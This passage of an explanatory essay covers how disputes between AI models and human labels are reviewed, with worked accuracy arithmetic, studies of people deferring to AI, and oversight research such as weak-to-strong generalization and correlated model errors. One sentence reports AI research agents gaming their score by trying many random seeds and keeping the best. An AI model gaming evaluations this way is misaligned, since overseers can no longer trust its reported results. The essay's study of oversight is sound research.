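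Counting the device as a fourth voter would therefore produce 14 ties. Nobody had outside evidence, so we don't know how many of the 14 lone specialists were right. The device also contradicted the specialists' unanimous decision on 85 patients, and in 79 of those cases it recommended a referral. A device that refers so readily will tend to agree with any specialist who recommends a referral, so its vote may reflect its referral threshold more than the state of the eye.

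In four patients, the three specialists and the device all gave different grades. Two of these patients had scars from earlier laser treatment. The device gave both the highest grade, while the specialists, after discussion, graded one as moderate and the other as mild. According to Grzybowski and colleagues, doctors generally regard such patients as having advanced disease even if it is no longer active, which supports the device's grades. But the dispute was about how to classify treated eyes, and a written rule would have settled it better than another vote.

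A *discordant item* is one on which a model's answer differs from the human label. Someone has to look at the item again to find out which is right.

### What reviewers decided

Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, tested an AI agent that looks up cancer patients' records at the Mayo Clinic and answers questions about them. The questions were whether radiotherapy had killed part of a patient's jawbone and whether prostate cancer or head-and-neck cancer had come back. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, contradicted the human label for 48 of 395 patients. Oncologists reviewed these cases and found that the label was wrong in 30 and the agent was wrong in 13. They couldn't decide the other five.

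The jawbone question accounts for 25 of the 30 label errors, mostly because the clinical information was outdated or wrongly documented. An outdated label may have been correct when somebody recorded it. On the two questions about recurrence, the reviewers found five label errors and six errors by the agent, so neither side did clearly better. The paper's figures also conflict, since its results table lists 18 agent errors after the review instead of 13, which would mean only 25 labels were wrong.

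Human raters can also miss most of the errors in a text. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, medical students, AI researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5 marked factual errors in each section. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections and reported errors in 692 of them. The human raters had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all 834.

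An individual rater found 21% of the sections with errors and the model found 71%, judged by a reference standard that includes these decisions. About one in ten of the model's flags was wrong, and it missed some faulty sections that raters had caught.

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on 124 sections from MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical chatbot answers. They chose sections where the model contradicted the original label. The experts agreed with the model on 51 of the 65 sections where only the model had reported an error, and with the original rater on 32 of the 59 where only the rater had reported one.

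*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared two models on 990 items from three public datasets. JEV is a cheap commercial model that gives a verdict and its probability without an explanation, and GPT-6 Astra is much more expensive. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses. JudgeBench uses the same task for difficult questions with objectively correct answers, and in HaluEval the model decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Human reviewers then relabelled all 163 items on which at least one of the models contradicted the dataset's label.

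| Review | Disputed items | Number | Model right | Label right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and colleagues | Jawbone damage | 36 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| | Prostate cancer recurrence | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | Head-and-neck cancer recurrence | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cecil and Freedman | MedExpert, only the model reports an error | 65 | 51 | 14 | 0 |
| | MedExpert, only the rater reports an error | 59 | 27 | 32 | 0 |
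| Li and colleagues | HaluEval, both models contradict the label | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| | RewardBench, both models contradict the label | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| | JudgeBench, both models contradict the label | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| | JudgeBench, only JEV contradicts the label | 60 | 0 | 56 | 4 |

The models were right in almost all of their disputes with the labels in some results and in none in others. A model is right in more of its disputes if it makes fewer mistakes, but also if the labels are bad. HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and one that is meant to be false, and the evidence supported 23 of the "false" answers that both models had accepted. On JudgeBench, where the models have to work out which answer is correct, the labels were much better and JEV was weaker. Agreement between the two models was not a reliable sign that the label was wrong. When both disagreed with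 a label on HaluEval, the label was nearly always wrong, but on JudgeBench the reviewers usually couldn't choose between the answers.

### Who reviewed the disputes, and what they saw

Holmes and colleagues were testing their own system. One oncologist reviewed the disputes in each dataset and chose between "RadOnc-GPT correct", "baseline label correct" and "indeterminate", so the reviewers probably knew which answer was the agent's. According to the paper, the agent's written reasons made their work easier. They can direct a reviewer to the right note in a long medical record, but they may also persuade her of something false. The TREC organisers reduced this risk by withholding the teams' arguments from the senior lawyers.

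Cecil and Freedman had less of a stake in the outcome, because they used a general-purpose model that another company had built. They recruited general practitioners online as their medical experts. Each expert judged a section, read the raters' and the model's comments, and judged it again. The comments changed 8% of all judgements from "no error" to "error", about a third of those that had started as "no error". In another 12% of cases the expert initially wanted to do more research, and nearly all of these also ended as "error".

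Some of the comments must have pointed out real mistakes. But a section counted as wrong if the expert reported an error either before or after reading the comments, so the comments could add errors to the count but not remove them. This favours whichever side reported an error, and may partly explain why the model and the original raters each won most of the disputes on MedExpert in which they had reported one. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but incorrect comment could have misled an expert. The experts also counted some mistakes that the original raters had been told they needn't check, such as false citations.

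The experts also agreed with each other little more often than chance would predict. Two of them reviewed the same section in 114 cases and reached the same verdict in 81%, but they reported errors so often that two people reporting them at random, at the same rate, would agree about 80% of the time. Professional fact-checkers compared the same 834 sections with published sources and found errors in 596, while the experts had reported errors in 692. The model found 80% of the sections the fact-checkers considered faulty, compared with 71% of those the experts did.

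Li and colleagues used the strictest procedure. A member of their team relabelled the items without seeing the original labels or the models' answers, and with pairs of responses in a shuffled order. A language model then labelled the same items, and one of the paper's authors decided the 39 where their labels differed. Both people knew the purpose of the study, so they weren't fully independent. But their decisions favoured GPT-6 over JEV by more than the original labels had, which we wouldn't expect if they had been trying to make JEV, the model in the paper's title, look good.

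### What a review of disputes can't find

A reviewer who looks only at disputed items can't find a mistake that the model and the label share. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes/no items. The labels are wrong on 80 of them, the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 30.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 890 | 50 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 30 |

Before any review, the model seems to be 92% accurate, because it matches the label on the 890 items where both are right and the 30 where both are wrong.

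Suppose an expert now reviews the 80 disputed items and makes no mistakes. She corrects 50 labels and confirms that the model was wrong on the other 30. By the corrected labels, the model is 97% accurate, but its true accuracy is 94% because it is also wrong on 30 items that nobody reviewed. The estimate before the review was 92%, so it has gone from two points too low to three points too high.

If m is the share of items on which the model is wrong, l the share on which the label is wrong and b the share on which both are, the three figures are:

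- Before review (the model's agreement score): 1 − m − l + 2b
- After perfect review of the disputes: 1 − m + b
- True accuracy: 1 − m

The review always overstates the accuracy of both the model and the original labels, by exactly the percentage of items on which both make the same error. After correcting 50 labels, the team would think the original labels were 95% accurate, when they were actually 92% accurate. The two-point difference between the model and the labels is still correct, so a careful review of disputes can show which is more accurate but not how accurate either is.

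In this example the expert sides with the model in 50 of 80 disputes, or 62.5%, the same share as in RadOnc-GPT. That share wouldn't change whether the model and the labels had no errors in common or 200. Holmes and colleagues didn't review the 347 patients on whom the agent and the label agreed. The agent's answers and the labels were based on the same medical records, so a misleading note could have caused the same mistake in both. Nobody knows how many of those shared answers were wrong, but if 3% were, the agent's accuracy would be just under 93% rather than the reported 95.4%.

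Skipping the review can be much worse. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the sections on which their first raters agreed, just six would have counted as errors. Only 2% of the model's flags would have looked correct, compared with 90% after the experts' review.

Their study also shows how a reference standard built from one model's flags can favour that model. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors in the run whose flags the experts had reviewed, but typically 67% in nine new runs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash typically found 59%. Nobody had reviewed its flags, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been real errors. Even so, both models did far better than the average rater.

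### Reviewing a sample of the agreed items

A team can correct this bias by also reviewing a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agree. Suppose the expert in the example reviews 184 of these 920 items and finds six on which both are wrong. She reviewed one in five, so both are probably wrong on about 30 of the 920. The model was also wrong on 30 disputed items, so it made about 60 errors in total, which gives an accuracy of about 94%.

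If the model is wrong on M disputed items, and a random sample of n out of A agreed items contains k errors, its estimated accuracy over all N items is

1 − (M + A × k/n) / N.

For the accuracy of the labels, M becomes the number of disputed items on which the label was wrong. The expert has to review 264 items instead of 80, still far fewer than 1,000. FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam included undisputed answers, which avoided the bias but took more work.

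The estimate comes from a small sample. Another 184 items could easily contain two errors or ten, which would put the model's accuracy at 96% or 92%. Li and colleagues' reviewers also relabelled 20 of the 827 items on which both models had matched the label. They confirmed 18 labels and couldn't decide on the other two. But even if a tenth of the 827 labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 12% of the time, so the check could have missed more than 80 errors.

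*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample. The researchers, who work at Amazon, were checking their own dataset of 12,726 product descriptions. A program based on language models had written each description and labelled it as supporting a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicting it or leaving it open. Seven other models judged every item three times, with a different prompt each time. The majority of these 21 votes contradicted the label on 1,416 items. An expert reviewed those items and found 946 wrong labels, so the labels seemed to be 92.6% accurate. Models produced both the labels and the votes here, but the method is the same for human labels.

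An auditor then checked 400 of the 11,310 items on which the label and the majority agreed. She or he found no errors in 100 items with a unanimous vote, and 12 errors in 300 items with some dissent. Unanimous items made up 40.8% of all the agreed ones, so the estimated error rate was

0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4% = 2.4%.

That is about 270 wrong labels that the disputes did not reveal, and counting them lowers the estimated accuracy of the original labels to 90.5%. The same correction would lower the accuracy of the models' majority vote from the reported 95.0% to about 93%. After the expert corrected the disputed labels, the dataset was an estimated 97.9% accurate, rather than the 100% that a review of disputes alone would suggest.

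It was sensible to take three quarters of the sample from items with some dissent, where errors are more likely, and then weight the results. But finding no errors in the 100 unanimous items doesn't prove that unanimous labels are always right. If 2% of them (about 90 labels) were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors 13% of the time. The models also shared so many mistakes that Scarinci and colleagues estimate the models' 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

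The auditor could see the majority's answer, which might have made it easier to accept. A second auditor, who couldn't see it, rejected only five of the 400 answers, so there is no sign that seeing it made the first auditor more lenient. By the second auditor's count, about 110 wrong labels had gone unnoticed instead of 270. However, the paper also reports that the two auditors gave different labels to only five items, when they must have differed on at least seven if one rejected 12 answers and the other rejected five. Both auditors were researchers on the project.

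### Why a rater may give way to a model

A team can save time by showing raters the model's answer and asking them to correct it. But a rater who would have given the right answer on their own may then accept the model's wrong one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI model's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led an expert to change their answer on whether the percentage was above 25%. The experts corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The rate must have been higher when the expert was right and the model wrongly contradicted them, because the 560 also include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements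 more often, though the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a similar experiment with X-rays and other radiographs, measured participants' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. These falls are net changes, so participants must have abandoned correct answers in at least that percentage of the cases the AI got wrong.

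*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most dramatic results, which come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have helped the radiologists. The researchers also built trust by starting with ten correct suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' accuracy was 62.5% with correct AI suggestions and 40.0% with incorrect ones. Correct suggestions may have widened that gap too.

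People don't always defer to AI, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive deference and four that didn't. The evidence of excessive deference was weaker for experts doing tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who knew little about the task and had no reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

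Paid labelling can resemble those studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice made people less accurate whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

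A rater sometimes has good reason to defer to the model. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, the model is right 94% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 80% of the time. She will make fewer mistakes if she always accepts its answer, and her agreement score will rise if her manager compares her with the model. But she then can't catch any of the model's errors.

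Deference also makes the model's errors harder to measure, because some of them no longer show up as disagreements. In the example with 1,000 items, only the raters were wrong on 50 and only the model was wrong on 30. Suppose the raters see the model's answers first and accept 25 of its 50 corrections, but also adopt its wrong answer on 10 of the 30 items they had right. The labels improve, from 80 errors to 65. But a perfect review of the remaining disputes would now find only 20 model errors and put the model's accuracy at 98%, although it is still 94%. Reviewing a random sample of the items on which the raters and the model agree could reveal the difference, as long as the reviewer doesn't defer to the model too.

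## How can people supervise a model that is sometimes right against them?

Experts can review some disputes between a model and its raters, but AI developers train models on far more items than experts can check. Suppose a model correctly reports a cracked rib that its raters missed. If the developer trains it to match the raters' label of "no fracture", the training penalises a correct answer. After enough such cases, the model may learn to predict what raters will write instead of whether a rib is broken. But if the developer lets the model overrule its raters, nobody corrects it when it is confidently wrong.

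In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the labels were wrong on 80, the model was wrong on 60, and both were wrong on 30. Training the model to reproduce every label would raise its errors from 60 to 80, and ignoring the labels would leave them at 60. Correctly settling all 80 disputes between the model and the labels would cut them to 30. Researchers are looking for ways to get some of that improvement without having an expert settle every dispute.

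### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A *weak supervisor* is a person or model that supplies training labels to a model more capable than itself. It is hard to study people supervising a model that knows more than they do, because often nobody has the correct answers needed to score the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore replaced the person with a small model. The team, at OpenAI, worked in three steps:

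1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new items, on which it made many mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

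(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that copies everything its supervisor does, including its errors, recovers nothing. The measure doesn't show how large the gap was. A student that reaches 89% with an 88% supervisor and a 90% ceiling has also recovered half, but it gets only one more item in 100 right than its supervisor.

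Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took millions of times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
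| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of ever larger models, each on the previous one's labels |
| Predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels |

The last task matters most for supervision, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Students also recovered least on this task.

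### Letting the student keep its own answer

Ordinary training penalises a student whenever it departs from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term that pulls the student towards its own answer:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, s).

For a yes/no question, the terms mean the following:

- f is the probability of "yes" that the student gives.
- w is the probability of "yes" that the weak supervisor gives.
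- s is the student's own answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the student's own answer.

Suppose the student gives a 90% probability of a fracture and the weak supervisor gives 20%. With α at 0.75, the two terms together pull the student towards 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%. The first term alone would pull it towards 20%. But the formula gives the same 80% if the supervisor is right, so it protects the student's confident mistakes as well as its confident correct answers.

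Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student learn the task from the labels before its own answers start to count in training. They also set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the answers in each batch became "yes", because about half of the correct answers were "yes". If only 10% of X-rays showed a fracture, that cut-off would produce many false alarms, and the team would have to estimate a better one from the weak labels.

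The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when the gap between the models was small, or when larger models did worse on a task even with correct labels. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement with the older GPT-2 models on a dataset about harmless responses, although it used a lower α of 0.2.

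The experiments also show why agreement with the supervisor is a bad way to choose between students. After ordinary training, many students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. The confidence loss lowered this agreement, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong.

Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

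### When a student can correct its teacher

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on if the errors in those labels are harder to learn than the correct answers. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Roughly, the theorem requires that items with wrong labels resemble many items with correct labels, and that the student usually gives similar items the same answer.

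Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 X-rays that all show a fracture, and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, each group of ten similar X-rays might contain one wrong label. A student model that treats similar images alike can't match that label without contradicting the other nine, so it answers "fracture" for all ten. It makes no errors, although 10% of the labels it learned from were wrong.

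Now suppose the 100 mistakes are exactly the X-rays with a faint crack, which look more like each other than like the rest. The student can match every label by learning to call a faint line a blood vessel. It then repeats all 100 mistakes, although the labels are as accurate as before. More data doesn't solve this problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers.

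Which items count as similar depends on the student. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else, but one that starts with some grasp of what sentences mean can correct the rule's mistakes and classify reviews that contain neither word.

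The student may learn more from some items than the supervisor knows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which builds on Lang and colleagues' theory, attributes part of the improvement to "overlap" items, which have both an easy and a hard sign. For example, an X-ray may show both a displaced bone and a faint line. The supervisor labels the X-ray correctly because of the displaced bone, and the student can learn from this example that the faint line also indicates a fracture. It may then recognise fractures in X-rays that show only the line.

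In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues compared how a student model learned from two sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but it hardly improved on the labels when the errors came from a supervisor it could imitate perfectly.

In an extreme version of the experiment, every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it without effort. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. This is a serious warning for human supervision, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. A student may find a small model's mistakes much harder to imitate than those of a radiologist whose textbooks it has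 read.

### Newer tests and larger models

Some researchers try to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of items with known answers to train a predictor that estimates from the supervisor's internal activity when the supervisor is right. The student then learns only from the labels predicted to be correct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead uses the strong model's own labels for questions it seems able to answer.

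The predictor is limited by the items with known answers it learns from. If none of them shows a faint crack, it may rate "no fracture" labels as reliable on faint cracks, where they are most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried a cruder filter that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

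In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion on predicting which chatbot response is better. They measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and recovered 97%, at a cost Anthropic puts at about $18,000.

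The agents never saw the answer key, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn what share of the gap they had recovered. The key therefore guided their choice of method, even though the student didn't train on it. People supervising a model that knows more than they do wouldn't have such a score. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best.

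The agents' methods worked less reliably on other tasks and on a larger model. Their best method also worked for checking mathematics and code. Another worked for mathematics but failed for code, where the strong model's first guesses were worse. A third, which resembled the Dawid–Skene method, estimated when the weak supervisor was likely to be wrong and combined the supervisor's label with the strong model's judgment. It recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.0, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance. The large model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences too crudely, by asking only for a choice between A and B.

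### Training on answers that fit together

A developer can also do without labels and look for a set of answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give each possible set of labels the score

U = c × P − I.

P measures how easily the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and c sets the balance between them. Suppose the items are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels mark exactly the correct solutions as "true", they follow a pattern that the model can use to predict each label from the rest. Random labels have no such pattern. Labelling every solution "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, but it would create contradictions, because two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

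There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

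| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

The blog task is the best evidence that a model can beat its raters in this way. The bloggers' own statements about their gender provided evidence independent of the raters, who were right only 60% of the time. The raters judged only 100 test items, so their true accuracy could have been nearer 70%, but the model did clearly better than that too.

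The result for chatbot responses is harder to interpret because its reference standard was the majority vote of four people. A model that was right when most of them were wrong would have lost points.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. But a model based on Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores, and it may share some of the assistant's preferences and mistakes.

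The method can find only patterns that are already salient to the model. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that such methods work when the model already describes the data well.

A model may also find a consistent pattern that isn't the truth. Labels that match what most radiologists would say, for example, could score highly because the majority view is easy to predict and needn't contradict itself. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on datasets containing patterns that a model could mistake for the truth. They included one that needs less compute than the method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues,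 which they didn't test, and produces labels of similar accuracy.

In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and a character in the question agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also roughly as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

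Methods trained on computer commands also struggled to recognise malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. They scored at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method trained only on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a large model, but 0.67 with a smaller one. So a few certain answers to easy questions can sometimes be more useful than many unlabelled examples of the real task.

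Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods precisely where they have no answer key.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction*, which is related to the Bayesian truth serum, judges an answer by how much it helps to predict what others report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models in three roles. The source and the target each give an answer, and the expert predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's.

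Suppose the expert initially assigns a 40% chance to the target reporting a fracture. After the expert reads the source's description of a line on the sixth rib, its estimate rises to 80%, and the target does report a fracture. The source gets credit for improving the prediction. It would get no credit for a vague answer that left the estimate at 40%, and it would lose credit for a made-up answer that lowered it. The scoring doesn't require the expert to determine whether the rib is broken, so the expert can be a weaker model than the ones it judges.

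*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method works for comparing models and resists deception. An invented answer is unlikely to help predict honest models' answers. Unlike an agreement score, the method can give credit to an answer that differs from the target's, as long as it makes the target's answer easier to predict.

But peer prediction can reward a shared mistake. If the source and the target both learned that faint lines are blood vessels, "no fracture" from one helps to predict "no fracture" from the other, so the wrong answer earns credit. A model that is alone in recognising the crack may earn less, because its answer leads the expert to expect the other model to report a fracture, which it doesn't. Peer prediction therefore works best when models fail in different ways.

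### What if the models share the same mistakes?

This is the main objection to using models to supervise other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are, after allowing for the overlap that one would expect by chance. A simple version of such a measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

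where two models "agree" on an item if both are right or both are wrong. It is 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items.

Suppose one model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 items, another is wrong on 80, and both are wrong on 30. They agree on 920 items, or 92%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about five items, and they would agree on about 87%. The measure is therefore about 0.4. The paper's version also considers whether the models favour the same wrong answer.

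*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that models acting as judges prefer models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes tend to become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, a second model will be a weaker check on the first just when people most need one. Scarinci and colleagues' study illustrates the problem, since the models' votes overlapped heavily.

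A student model doesn't necessarily learn its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only mistakes in the labels. If the student had learned the same false belief from its earlier training data, the labels would reinforce it.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the students improved because they had already been trained on human-written answers to similar questions. They used an image model that had learned from pictures without labels as the student. Its supervisor was 56.6% accurate, and the student reached 64.2%, recovering 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the 74.9% ceiling. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on training on people's answers. This result doesn't show that the two models' remaining mistakes were independent.

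A more practical approach is to choose supervisors that make different mistakes from the model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that student models gain more when they and their supervisors know different things. For a labelling team, it matters most whether the model and the raters make different mistakes. Two models that miss the same errors can't catch them in each other's work, but either may still catch errors that people make.

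### What to do with one disputed answer

If a model reports a fracture and three radiologists all reject it, neither their vote nor the model's record on other X-rays should settle the matter automatically. A model that is usually right in disputes may be wrong about this kind of image.

If the decision matters enough and outside evidence is available, the hospital should get that evidence. A CT scan may be worthwhile even if the model is probably wrong, just as a single reader's decision to recall a patient can justify more tests in breast screening. For a legal or scientific question, the equivalent might be a missing document, a repeated experiment or a formal proof.

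If such evidence is too expensive, the supervisor can ask the model for an argument that someone can check. If the model marks the sixth rib, a radiologist can look there, which she can't do if it only gives a confidence of 95%. The mark can also be evidence against the model. In Warren and colleagues' study, the software had flagged some women with cancer for recall but marked the wrong place. In a contract dispute, the model could quote the clause it relies on, and the lawyer could check that the clause exists and that the model has interpreted it correctly.

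A fluent explanation isn't enough reason to accept a model's answer. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but not more accurate. The reviewer should therefore record her own answer before she reads the model's argument, and she should also see the best argument for the other side. If she still can't verify the decisive step, the argument shouldn't change the label.

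When neither evidence nor argument settles the question, the team can record the dispute, with both answers, the reasons for each and the evidence that would decide between them. The doctor may still have to act, for example by treating the rib as possibly broken, but the team doesn't have to record that precaution as "fracture present" in the database.

During training, the developer can leave the item out or give it an uncertain target, such as a 50% probability of a fracture. The developer should also record why the target is uncertain. The lack of a scan calls for different action from a guideline that doesn't cover healed fractures, although both might appear as 50% in the training data.

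Disputed items should also stay in the evaluation, because removing them would make the model look better or worse than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items remain in dispute, and the model matches the label on 930 of the other 980. The team can report the model's measured accuracy as a range, from 93% if it is wrong on all 20 to 95% if it is right on all of them. If a scan later settles a dispute, the team can correct the label and narrow the range.
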